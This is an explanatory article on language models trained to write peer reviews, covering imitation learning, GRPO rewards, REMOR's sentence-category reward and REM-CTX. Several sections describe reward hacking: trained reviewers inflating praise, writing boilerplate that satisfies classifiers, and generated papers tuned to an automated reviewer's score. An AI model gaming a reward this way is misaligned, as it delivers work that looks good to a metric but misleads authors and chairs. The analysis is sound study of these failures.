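# Automated peer reviewers trained by reinforcement learning, and why their reviews become generic

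## What a trained reviewer is and what counts as a generic review

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's paper before publication, criticise it, and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. An automated peer reviewer is a language model that reads the paper and writes the review. Any general-purpose chatbot can do this if a user asks, but a trained reviewer is a model whose developers have adjusted its parameters for the task. At first, developers trained models to imitate human reviews. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reviews and training makes those that earn a higher numerical reward more likely.

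People often complain that machine-written reviews are generic, meaning that the criticisms sound reasonable but would sound just as reasonable in a review of a different paper. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list overly positive and generic feedback among the failings of plain prompting that led researchers to train models for reviewing. Training with rewards can make reviews more or less generic, depending on what the rewards measure.

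### From review to decision

Much of the work on trained reviewers uses data from machine learning conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) explains that three to five reviewers typically read each submission. Each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, then gives separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, a confidence score, and an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the rating had to be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. For 2026 the conference changed the scale to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a 6 given before the change is not quite equivalent to a 6 given after it.

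The authors then post a response, usually called a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their text and scores after reading it. ICLR accepted about 32% of its submissions in 2025. The rating is only advice to the people who decide. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) make the initial accept or reject decisions with more senior chairs after the discussion. A review therefore needs to give the chair grounds for a decision and tell the authors what to fix, and a comment that helps one can be useless to the other.

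Training became possible because ICLR publishes all of this, including for rejected papers, on OpenReview, a website that hosts the reviewing process, under a licence that permits reuse. Earlier datasets were much smaller. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) released the first public collection for research, with 10,700 reviews. The dataset behind *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) had about 28,000, but its NeurIPS portion covered only accepted papers. ICLR 2025 alone produced 46,748 reviews of 11,672 papers. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (Sun, Shen and van der Schaar, 2025) counts more than 36,000 ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025, typically with several expert reviews, a chair's summary and a final outcome, and often a rebuttal. Each such submission gives a model developer an input,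 several example outputs and a numerical label.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that some datasets pair reviews with the revised paper, in which the criticisms have already been addressed. A model trained on these pairs may learn to write criticisms that don't depend on the text, because the faults they describe are no longer there. *Re2* (2025), a dataset for training reviewers, avoids this by collecting initial submissions, along with ratings, rebuttals, score changes and decisions.

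### How a model learns to review

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method. The model receives a paper and a human review of it, and training makes each successive word of that review a little more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as an update on single tokens (words or pieces of words). The model learns the format of a review and the things reviewers usually write. But the procedure doesn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so the model learns to imitate careless reviews as much as brilliant ones.

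Reinforcement learning scores whole outputs instead, and it also pushes the model away from outputs that score badly. The model being trained is called the policy. The most important algorithm here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average.

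In an invented example, the policy writes six reviews of a paper that presents a method for compressing language models, and a scoring procedure gives each review a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.216. Each review's advantage, the number used to update the policy, is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

| Review | Content | Reward | Advantage | Effect |
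|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Praise only | 0.2 | −1.39 | Less likely |
| B | Two weaknesses, one of them mistaken | 0.4 | −0.46 | Less likely |
| C | Three complaints with no detail | 0.4 | −0.46 | Less likely |
| D | One serious flaw, precisely described | 0.5 | 0 | No change |
| E | Four weaknesses, two of them precise | 0.6 | +0.46 | More likely |
| F | Ten plausible weaknesses, most of which fit any compression paper | 0.9 | +1.85 | Much more likely |

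The rewards are made up, and a better scoring procedure might well put D on top. The arithmetic would be the same, and over thousands of papers, with larger groups than this one (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question), the policy drifts towards whatever kind of review the scorer scores highest.

In the standard version of the method, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so the filler in review F becomes more likely along with whatever earned the 0.9. The comparison is also purely relative. If all six reviews are poor, the least poor one still gets reinforced, and if all six earn the same reward, nothing changes. With a noisy scorer, dividing by the standard deviation can turn small scoring errors into full-sized updates. If the six rewards had been 0.47, 0.49, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, the advantages would be exactly those in the table, even though the rewards barely differ.

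The reward can come from a simple rule, a reward model or a judge model. A simple rule is enough when there is something to check the output against. A reward model scores an output, and that score is the reward. Developers often train it on examples of which outputs people prefer. A judge model is a language model that is given a review, often with a written list of criteria called a rubric, and grades it or picks the better of two reviews.

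Fichtl and colleagues used a judge to evaluate reviews, not to train a reviewer, but their results show how using one as a reward could go wrong. They had GPT-5 grade reviews of 50 ICLR papers on five criteria and give each review an overall mark out of 7. Human reviews averaged 3.5 overall, and GPT-5's own reviews averaged 6.7. They warn that the judge may be biased towards text like its own. GPT-5's reviews also received practically the same score on each criterion for every paper. If six sampled reviews of one paper also got identical grades, GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

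### Why reviewing is hard to reward

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. Sun and colleagues note that open-ended tasks such as research evaluation lack this kind of scalable feedback, which makes it hard to train models for them and to evaluate the models' performance.

The rating is the one part of a review that can be checked. A developer can reward a model for giving a rating close to the human reviewers' average, as ReviewRL did in 2025 in one part of its reward. But this target is imprecise, because reviewers disagree and revise their ratings. For ICLR papers with four reviews, Kargaran and colleagues found that the most common lowest score was 3, the most common middle score 5 and the most common highest score 6. About a quarter of individual ratings in 2025 changed after the authors' response, nearly always upwards. It therefore matters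 whether the training data contain ratings from before or after the rebuttal, since a model that sees only the initial paper cannot predict what the authors will argue later. Many different reviews are also compatible with the same rating.

The text of a review has no answer key. A model could be rewarded for making the same criticisms as human reviewers, but reviewers of the same paper mostly make different ones. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to split reviews into single criticisms and match those that raise the same problem. At ICLR 2020, well before ChatGPT, a review contained about seven criticisms, and two reviews of the same paper had only 0.48 criticisms in common on average. A third review added about six new ones. The measured overlap depends on which model does the matching, but it was low with every model Gusev tried. Fichtl and colleagues let one broad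 concern match several narrower ones and found more overlap. A single human review covered 27% of the weaknesses that a paper's other reviewers had raised at ICLR, and 14% at the journal *Nature Communications*.

A competent human reviewer would therefore fail if graded against another competent reviewer's report. When a model raises a point that no human raised, the point may be wrong, trivial, or the most important thing anyone has noticed about the paper. It takes an expert some time to find out which, so developers fall back on rewards that are easy to compute, such as the presence of certain kinds of comment or a judge's preference. Lambert calls such rewards proxies and warns that a policy can over-optimise them. If the reward goes up but the thing it was meant to measure does not, this is usually called reward hacking.

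### What makes a criticism generic

A generic criticism is one that a reviewer could apply to most papers in a field with little or no change. The closest thing to an official definition comes from the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. According to the guidelines, the criticism that a paper would be more complete with some addition X "can be made for most papers" and is valid only if the paper's argument depends on X.

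Return to the invented compression paper, and suppose that its abstract promises a method for models of any size, while the experiments cover two small ones. A generic comment on this flaw might run:

> The experimental evaluation is limited. Results on more models would strengthen the paper.

A specific comment on the same flaw:

> The abstract claims that the method works at any model size, but the two models tested have 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the loss in accuracy grows from 1 point on the smaller model to 4 on the larger. A run at 8 billion would test the claim.

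Both comments are true of this paper. The generic comment would probably also be true of another paper, but the specific comment would be false or make no sense there. The specific comment also meets the ACL Rolling Review condition, because it names the claim that depends on the missing experiment. A chair who reads only the generic comment cannot tell whether the gap is fatal or minor.

The generic version is still useful, because it is correct and authors who had not thought about larger models would do well to act on it. ICLR's guide for reviewers includes two sample reviews as examples of good practice. The one that leans towards rejection contains questions that would suit a large share of papers in its area, such as how the authors tuned their parameters and why they did so few runs. Those questions support a serious criticism, that most of the results are not statistically significant.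 Many faults in research are common, and a good reviewer mentions them. Such comments become a problem when they crowd out other comments, or when a model makes them without checking whether they apply.

Counting stock phrases gives a rough idea of how often that risk arises. Fichtl and colleagues searched the weaknesses and suggestions in machine-written ICLR reviews for wording that would suit almost any machine learning paper, such as requests for more real-world datasets or for a hyperparameter sensitivity analysis (a test of how much results depend on the chosen settings). Each phrase appeared in Llama 4 Scout's reviews for 9 to 37 of 50 papers, in Qwen3-VL's for 2 to 24, and in GPT-5's for at most 8. No phrase appeared more than 14 times across 192 human reviews. The machine reviews were several times longer than the human ones, which gives any phrase more chances to appear, but length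 cannot be the main explanation because GPT-5 wrote the longest reviews and used the phrases least of the three models. None of the models had been trained as a reviewer, so the counts show the sort of habits a model may have before that training begins.

Generic comments differ from vague ones, though people often confuse the two. A vague comment fails to say what is wrong. "The proof of Lemma 3 is unconvincing" is vague, but it applies to only one paper. "Report the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds" is a clear instruction that would suit nearly every experimental paper in machine learning. The ACL Rolling Review guidelines have a table of fixes for vagueness, such as writing which parts are missing from the description of X instead of writing that X is not clear. These fixes make a comment more precise but don't guarantee that it depends on the paper. Llama 4 Scout, for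 example, attached an explicit recommendation to 98% of the weaknesses it raised, against 69% for human reviewers, but it also used stock phrases the most. A reward for clear instructions could therefore fail to reduce generic criticism, which is one reason formal measures score specificity separately from actionability.

A comment is repeated when other reviewers of the same paper also make it, whether or not it is generic. If three reviewers independently notice that Theorem 2 already appears in an earlier article, their point is repeated but specific, and their agreement is valuable to the chair. A generic remark about limited experiments may come from only one of a paper's four reviewers. Repetition is harmful when the extra reviews add nothing, because a conference asks for several reviewers in the hope that they will find different problems. Gusev's method measures repetition. It treats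 two criticisms as the same only when they concern the same problem in the same element of the same paper. In a validation sample, it found 11.1% overlap between reviews of one paper and 0.4% between reviews of different papers. A model that asked every author for more datasets would therefore barely raise the second figure.

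## Reviewers trained to imitate human reviews, up to early 2025

When Kang and colleagues released PeerRead in 2018, they mentioned that a model might one day generate a review from a paper, but they set two easier tasks: predicting whether a conference accepts a paper, and predicting the scores reviewers give for qualities such as clarity and originality. Their acceptance classifiers used simple features, such as the length of the title and whether the abstract contains words like "deep" and "neural". On ICLR 2017 papers the best classifier was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing "reject".

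Three years later, *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* fine-tuned BART, a language model, to write reviews. BART could take in only about 1,000 tokens, so it received sentences extracted from each paper. The model usually summarised papers correctly. Its criticisms were much worse, and the evidence it gave for them was unreliable most of the time. It asked about one question in every three reviews, while human reviewers asked two per review.

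### Prompting a general-purpose model

By 2023, a chatbot could review a whole paper with no special training. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the text of papers and asked for reasons to accept or reject them and for suggested improvements. Of 308 researchers who tried this on their own papers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful. GPT-4 was about twice as likely as human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets. But human reviewers were almost seven times as likely to ask for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), and they commented on novelty more than ten times as often.

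More elaborate prompting could produce more detailed reviews. *MARG* (2024) describes a group of GPT-4 agents that share information about different parts of a paper and discuss their comments before finalizing them. In a user study, these comments were notably more specific than those from simpler methods. But users rated most comments from every method as bad, and 38 to 48% as highly inaccurate. A detailed comment can be wrong in many more ways than a generic one, such as a suggestion to use more datasets.

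A review can also reach a reasonable verdict but miss the main reasons for it. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes research papers automatically, includes a prompted reviewer. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested this reviewer on seven papers the system had written. The reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed all the serious faults that the evaluators had identified.

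### Fine-tuning on human reviews

In *Reviewer2*, Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024) argued that asking a model for "a review" leaves too much open, because one reviewer might write about the proofs and another about the baselines. They split the work between two fine-tuned models, each based on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first model reads the paper and writes an aspect prompt, a short set of questions for the review to address. The second takes the paper and the prompt and writes the review. Existing datasets had no such prompts, so Gao and colleagues had a larger Llama 2 model write the questions that each human review seemed to answer. The same model then graded the questions out of 5 and, if they scored lower than 5, generated new ones, up to a limit. The finished dataset had 27,805 papers and 99,727 reviews.

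Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, fine-tuned a model with 123 billion parameters, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. For each paper, it writes several reviews, from the harshest reviewer to the most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's decision. Its score differed from the average of a paper's other reviewers by 0.92 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. Weng and colleagues point out that this comparison measures the consistency of scores and misses much of what an expert review contains.

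CycleReviewer learned to write reviews by imitation, without rewards for writing better ones, although Wu and colleagues list the project under reinforcement learning. The project used rewards to train CycleResearcher, which writes papers. CycleResearcher wrote three papers from the same list of references (with made-up experimental results, to save time), and CycleReviewer scored them. Training then made CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write papers like the lowest-scoring one.

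The project is also an early example of what can happen when developers select strongly for an automated reviewer's score. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers at a time and kept the best by CycleReviewer's score, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02. CycleReviewer gave real accepted papers only 5.69. Three human experts then read papers chosen this way and gave them 4.8 on average, below the average of about 5.5 for all ICLR 2024 submissions. Three experts are a small panel, but a gap of more than two points is hard to explain by their taste.

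In *OpenReviewer* (December 2024), Idahl and Ahmadi fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to imitate human reviews, using 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept only reviews whose writers had declared high confidence. They also used the earliest available version of each paper, so that most of the faults named in the reviews would still be there. Fine-tuning largely removed the excessive praise that general-purpose models give. On 400 new papers, OpenReviewer's average rating was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human average, while general-purpose models averaged between 6.9 and 8.1.

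It is less clear whether the training also improved the criticisms. Idahl and Ahmadi asked GPT-4o which of two reviews was closer to the human reviews of the same paper, and it chose OpenReviewer's over GPT-4o's own for 60% of papers. They acknowledge that this test treats similarity to human reviews as a measure of quality. A model could do well on it partly by writing the sentences that human reviewers write most often. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, concludes that training on human reviews can improve review-style text, but that predicting acceptance is a narrow proxy for the quality of a review.

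### DeepReview

A published review gives the reviewer's conclusions but little of the work behind them. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing work. They gathered 18,976 submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025, with their reviews, author responses, scores, decisions and meta-reviews (the area chairs' summaries). The final training set, DeepReview-13K, covers 13,378 papers. For each one, other language models wrote a chain of reasoning from the paper to a final review.

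The first of the chain's three stages is novelty verification, in which a model writes questions about the paper's originality and answers them using a literature search.

In the next stage, multi-dimension review, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct takes each human review together with the authors' reply and rewrites the criticisms as suggestions, drawing on any experiments, proofs or implementation details in the reply. For the invented compression paper, suppose a reviewer had complained only that the experiments were limited, and the authors had replied with results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Qwen could then rewrite the complaint as a suggestion to run a test at that size, and specify what to measure. The replies help make generic criticisms specific because the authors know what their paper lacked.

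But the reviewer did not have the authors' reply, and the trained model won't have it either. This does no harm when the missing experiment is obvious from the paper. When it isn't, the model may learn to supply concrete details it has no way to work out, and some of them will be wrong.

In the last stage, reliability verification, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking looks for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigns the comment a confidence level. Qwen then combines the original meta-review, the reviewers' comments and the results of these checks into a new meta-review, which is the final text the trained model learns to write. The trained model therefore imitates human reviewers indirectly, by learning from largely human criticisms that a machine has reworded.

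Zhu and colleagues also used Qwen to filter the samples. It checked whether the reasoning and the final review contradicted each other and whether any part was missing, and they dropped the samples that failed. These checks covered only consistency and completeness, so a sample could pass with a criticism that was mistaken or generic enough to apply to many other papers. Zhu and colleagues warn that synthetic data may not capture the complexities of real reviewing.

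Zhu and colleagues then trained DeepReviewer-14B by supervised fine-tuning of Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. DeepReviewer writes out long chains of reasoning, like the reasoning models that other developers were training with reinforcement learning at the time, but it was trained without reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues cut each training sample to three lengths so that users can choose how much of the chain the model writes. In Fast mode, the model writes only the final review and scores, in about 3,000 tokens. Standard mode adds the multi-dimension review and the reliability check, for about 8,000 tokens, and Best mode adds the novelty stage and its literature search, for about 14,500. In Standard mode, users can also set the number of simulated reviewers from one to six. The benefit of extra reviewers was uneven, and Zhu and colleagues suspect the reason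 is that most papers in the training data had about four reviewers.

Later reward-trained systems were built on DeepReview's data and compared against its model. For example, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their *ReviewRL* model on the ICLR 2024 part of the dataset before applying any rewards. Without this step, training became unstable and the model's ratings collapsed to around 6. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so the rewards acted on habits that came partly from this dataset.

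### Early signs of generic text

Researchers had noticed that machine-written reviews were generic well before anyone used reinforcement learning to train a reviewer. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), NLP experts marked the deficient passages in human and machine-written reviews. The machine-written reviews had more deficient passages and often contained comments that were not specific to the paper under review.

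Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, read 32 reviews of five ICLR 2021 papers, half of them by humans and half by GPT-4o. The human reviews usually referred to particular sections, tables or results, while GPT-4o's were more general. None of GPT-4o's reviews referred to a specific piece of earlier work. Most of them also made very similar generic criticisms that the human reviewers of the same papers had not made, such as asking for comparisons on more datasets without naming any, or complaining of a lack of clarity without saying where.

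Comments on novelty show how human and GPT-4o reviews can differ. One human reviewer named a 2020 paper, explained how the new method differed from it, and doubted that the difference was large enough. GPT-4o wrote in a review that a component called TDM was not novel enough "relative to prior work" but did not elaborate, so the same sentence would fit thousands of papers if the component's name were changed.

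Yu and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would help. They told GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to refer to specific elements of the paper, discuss related work, and avoid feedback that could apply to almost any paper. They measured the effect only by how easily software could tell the resulting reviews from human ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, their own detector went from 0.995 to 0.997, and the best existing one from 0.982 to 0.977. They conclude that the gap between human and machine reviews is systematic and not a product of the prompt. That may be right, but a detector can recognise a machine's style even in a review full of precise references, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new instructions made the criticisms more specific. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

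Liang and colleagues, however, found evidence that GPT-4's feedback was specific to the paper it reviewed. They measured how many of its comments matched those of a human reviewer of the same paper, then swapped the feedback between papers and measured again. Swapping should make little difference if the comments would fit any paper, but the overlap fell from 39% to 4% for ICLR papers and from 31% to 0.4% for papers in *Nature* family journals.

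This rules out that GPT-4 wrote the same review for every paper, but it is weaker evidence that single criticisms were specific. A comment like the one about TDM contains a term from the paper, so a matching procedure may well fail to match it with the same complaint about another component. The researchers who tried the system on their own papers also rated its specificity lower than the swapping test would suggest. Only 14% found it more specific than many human reviewers, and another 17% found it about as specific as a typical one.

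### Why imitation favours the average criticism

GPT-4 and GPT-4o had no special training in reviewing, so their reviews can't show what fine-tuning on human reviews does. There is still good reason to expect such fine-tuning to produce generic text, because the most probable next sentence is one that many reviews share.

Suppose that 30% of human reviewers, when discussing the compression paper's experiments, would write that the experiments are limited. The other 70% would each raise one of fourteen specific problems, with 5% of all reviewers choosing each problem. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would give the generic sentence a probability of 0.30 and each specific one 0.05. The generic sentence would be six times as likely as any specific one, even though most reviewers would write something specific.

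How often the model writes the generic sentence depends on how its developers generate text. If the model follows the learned probabilities, the sentence appears 30% of the time, as it does in human reviews. Developers often lower a parameter called temperature, which makes likely options even more likely. Zhu and colleagues used 0.4, which in this example means raising each probability to the power of 2.5 (1 divided by 0.4) and rescaling, so the generic sentence goes from 30% to about 86%. Idahl and Ahmadi used 0, at which the model always takes the likeliest option. Real models choose tokens, not whole sentences, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a lower temperature still favours generic sentences.

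The 2021 model in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* put a sentence calling the paper well written and easy to follow in more than 90% of the reviews it generated, although such a sentence occurred in the reviews of only a little over 10% of the training papers. The model generated its reviews with beam search, a procedure that looks for a highly probable sequence of words.

Gao and colleagues saw reviews become more generic during training. They measured how similar a generated review was to the closest human review of the same paper, and subtracted its similarity to human reviews of other papers. The difference is small for a generic review, because it resembles reviews of other papers about as much as reviews of its own. For models fine-tuned without aspect prompts, the difference shrank as training went on. In one example, the model described the paper's contribution as a "differentiable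 data generation pipeline" after 500 training steps, but after 2,000 steps it wrote that the paper was well written and the method technically sound.

When the models received aspect prompts, the difference grew with training instead. Gao and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which aspect the reviewer had in mind. Without a prompt, a model does best by writing something close to all the reviews, which they call a "mean review". Once a prompt names the aspect, fewer sentences are plausible and a specific one can be the most probable. In a related test, the model without prompts was about as similar to a paper's human reviews on average as Reviewer2, but less similar to the closest one. That comparison somewhat favors Reviewer2, since its prompts came from the human reviews.

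A model's preference for shared criticisms can help the area chair, because a point that three reviewers of one paper make independently is probably important. Liang and colleagues found this preference in GPT-4 even without fine-tuning. It raised 15% of the points that only one ICLR reviewer had made, and 39% of those that three or more had made. But imitation also favours sentences that reviewers share across papers, and the training procedure has no separate way of discouraging them.

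A higher temperature would reduce the stock sentences to their frequency in human reviews, but it would not make the specific sentences true. In the example, a model that can't identify which of the fourteen problems the compression paper has would pick one roughly at random. That criticism would sound careful but usually be wrong, while the complaint about limited experiments would usually be right.

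## Rewards for the kinds of sentence a review contains, from May 2025

Fine-tuning on human reviews doesn't separately reward a model for the parts of a review that help authors. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) tried to add such a reward with reinforcement learning, to correct the shallow comments and excessive praise of earlier machine reviewers. Their reward depends mainly on how many of a review's sentences criticise, make suggestions, give examples and so on, and it doesn't need a human review of the same paper for comparison.

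### How REMOR computes its reward

The sentence categories come from research on biomedical journals. In *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023) studied whether frequently cited journals receive better reviews. They labelled 2,000 review sentences by hand, answering eight yes-or-no questions about each. Four questions ask whether the sentence comments on the methods, the presentation, the results and their interpretation, or the importance of the work. The other four ask whether it makes a suggestion, gives an example to support a comment, praises, or criticises. The answer can be yes to several questions for the same sentence. The researchers then trained eight small language models, one per question, to label sentences automatically.

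REMOR applies classifiers of this kind to every sentence of a generated review. For each of eight categories, it calculates the share of sentences that get a yes. The classifiers take one sentence at a time as input, without the paper.

The ninth score, METEOR, does use the manuscript. Researchers designed METEOR to grade a machine translation by the words it shares with a human translation, and Taechoyotin and Acuna use it to compare the review with the manuscript. In its original form, METEOR combines precision (the share of the review's words that match words in the manuscript) with recall (the share of the manuscript's words that the review matches). It gives recall nine times the weight of precision and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.

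Suppose half the words of a 500-word review match words in an 8,000-word paper. The review's precision is 0.5, its recall is about 0.03, and its METEOR score is about 0.034 before any penalty. A 1,000-word review with the same precision would get about 0.068. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more and reusing the paper's words.

The reward is a weighted sum of the nine scores. Training uses GRPO with four reviews per paper.

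REMOR divides the count for each of its eight categories by the number of sentences, so a review can't raise these shares just by being longer. But the eight shares add up to the average number of categories per sentence, so the policy can gain by writing sentences that each fit several categories.

Before reinforcement learning began, Taechoyotin and Acuna also used the reward to select reviews for fine-tuning. They scored 16,800 human reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2020 and kept the top tenth. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning to go with these reviews, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the result. With all nine weights equal, this fine-tuning raised the model's average reward from 1.317 to 2.349.

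### Scoring a boilerplate review

The five sentences below would fit almost any machine learning paper. The labels follow Severin and colleagues' questions, though a classifier might assign some of them differently.

| Sentence | Categories |
|---|---|
| The paper addresses an important and interesting topic. | Importance, praise |
| The method is sound and the paper is well written. | Methods, presentation, praise |
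| However, the experiments are limited, and it is unclear whether the results support the conclusions. | Methods, results, criticism |
| Please add more datasets and discuss the results in more detail. | Methods, results, suggestion |
| For example, the captions of some figures are confusing and need more explanation. | Presentation, example, criticism, suggestion |

The five sentences have 15 labels, so the eight shares add up to 3.0. METEOR adds less than 0.01 because the review is so short. Human reviews of ICLR papers average a total of 1.654 across all nine scores.

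The specific comment on the invented compression paper also scores 3.0, with six labels across two sentences. The first sentence compares the abstract's claim with the results for two models, and counts as criticism, methods, results and example. The second proposes a run at 8 billion parameters, and counts as suggestion and methods.

A more compact piece of boilerplate could score much higher:

> The topic is important and the paper is well written, but the experiments are limited, so please add datasets and discuss the results further, for example in the figure captions.

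This sentence satisfies all eight questions. As a complete review, it would earn 8 of the 9 available points, even though someone could write it without reading the paper.

### Equal weights and weights from human votes

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two versions of the model. REMOR-U gives all nine scores the same weight, while REMOR-H uses weights derived from human preferences. The preferences came from a competition that Taechoyotin et al. ran in *MAMORX*, where people compared human and machine-written reviews of the same paper and voted for the better one. Taechoyotin and Acuna used 130 of these votes to fit a statistical model that predicts votes from the nine scores. They scaled the resulting weights to add up to nine. METEOR received 8.67, suggestions 0.16, importance 0.11, and the other six categories, including criticism, 0.01 each.

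They suggest that voters valued METEOR because it reflects how directly the comments relate to the work, and saw criticism as a negative. But there were only 130 votes, and the weights depended heavily on the fitting method. A different method gave criticism a weight of 1.50 and METEOR 3.63. The chosen weights predicted the votes best, but with an F1 of only 0.57. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) METEOR scores are also much smaller than the other scores, so METEOR needs a large weight to have any effect.

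The voters may have preferred longer reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues found such a bias in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, reported in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, partly by copying in the paper's abstract, which would also raise METEOR. The 458 evaluators each saw one version of one review, and scored the padded versions 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. If the voters in the *MAMORX* competition had the same bias, the weights would have passed it on to REMOR-H. Taechoyotin and Acuna did find REMOR-H's reviews too long and redundant, and judged REMOR-U's to be better.

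### What it means to outscore human reviewers

Both versions scored much higher than human reviewers on the reward. The table gives the average totals under both sets of weights and four of the nine scores.

| Reviews | Praise | Criticism | Suggestion | METEOR | Total, equal weights | Total, vote-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.129 | 0.212 | 0.175 | 0.026 | 1.654 | 0.285 |
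| Fine-tuned model | 0.263 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.022 | 2.349 | 0.276 |
| REMOR-U | 0.605 | 0.310 | 0.548 | 0.034 | 3.884 | 0.470 |
| REMOR-H | 0.333 | 0.169 | 0.378 | 0.063 | 2.614 | 0.670 |

These averages come from the ICLR papers that also supplied the training data. On papers from two other conferences, REMOR-U scored 3.292 and human reviewers scored 1.762, a smaller but still large lead for REMOR-U.

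Praise contributed more to REMOR-U's lead in the table than any other category. The classifiers found praise in 61% of REMOR-U's sentences, compared with 13% of human reviewers'. Criticism accounted for only about 4% of the lead. The project set out to reduce excessive praise, but its reward gives a point of praise the same value as a point of criticism. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness in additive rewards generally, where an output that misses something critical can make up the loss on easier criteria.

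Human reviewers don't try to praise, criticise and suggest in every sentence, and have no reason to. The reward sets no sensible level for any category, so a higher share always counts as better. Severin and colleagues found that reviews for the most cited journals were about twice as long as those for the least cited and paid more attention to methods, but devoted a smaller share of sentences to suggestions and presentation. By their estimates, the differences in shares almost cancel out when all eight categories are added together, so REMOR's equally weighted reward would hardly distinguish the two groups.

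Long before REMOR, models could cover many topics without reviewing well. The 2021 systems in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* scored up to 14 percentage points higher than human reviewers on covering different aspects of a paper, but at least 32 points lower on supporting their negative comments with valid evidence.

More recent experiments outside peer review are also a reason for caution. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions by rewarding it for meeting the criteria in a rubric. Even when a strong model checked the answers during training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Each question had its own rubric,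 whereas REMOR uses the same categories for every paper.

Taechoyotin and Acuna publish a few sample reviews that help show what the reward favours. One low-reward human review begins by explaining how a model converts random vectors into graphs, updating one row of a matrix at a time. REMOR-U's high-reward review of the same paper asks for "more intuitive explanations or examples" and says the experiments could have been better organised. It also mentions a theorem and compares two datasets by name, so it isn't wholly generic, but most of its requests would suit many other papers.

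REMOR-U's high score therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy the classifiers. It gives little evidence of whether authors or area chairs would find the reviews more useful. Taechoyotin and Acuna had no experts rate the reviews, and they say that a blinded human evaluation should check their findings.

### Adding figures and novelty in REM-CTX

One way to make such a reward depend more on the paper under review is to give the reviewer information about that paper and reward the reviewer for using it. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, April 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's input includes descriptions of the paper's figures, written by Claude Sonnet 4, and an assessment of the paper's novelty, written by another model after a literature search.

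The reward keeps REMOR's nine scores, now called aspect coverage, and adds two correspondence rewards, one for figures and one for novelty. It also rewards writing out reasoning before the review. All the parts have equal weight.

To compute the figure reward, a classifier decides whether each sentence is relevant (it involves the figures) and whether it is consistent with the figure descriptions. The novelty reward works in the same way with the novelty assessment. Each reward is a ratio:

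> Correspondence = number of relevant sentences that are consistent ÷ number of relevant sentences

If there are no relevant sentences, the reward is 0.

A review with one relevant, consistent sentence scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1, the maximum. A review that discusses ten points about the figures and conflicts with the descriptions on one of them scores 0.9. If the boilerplate review also contained the sentence "The figures illustrate the method well", and the classifier judged this to be its only relevant sentence and consistent, the review would earn the full figure reward, which is worth as much as raising the share of critical sentences from 0 to 1. "The work combines existing ideas in a new way" could likewise earn the full novelty reward, as long as the assessment was moderately favourable.

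The ratio also penalises disagreement with the novelty assessment, even when the reviewer is right. If the literature search missed an important earlier paper, a reviewer that pointed this out might contradict the assessment and lose reward.

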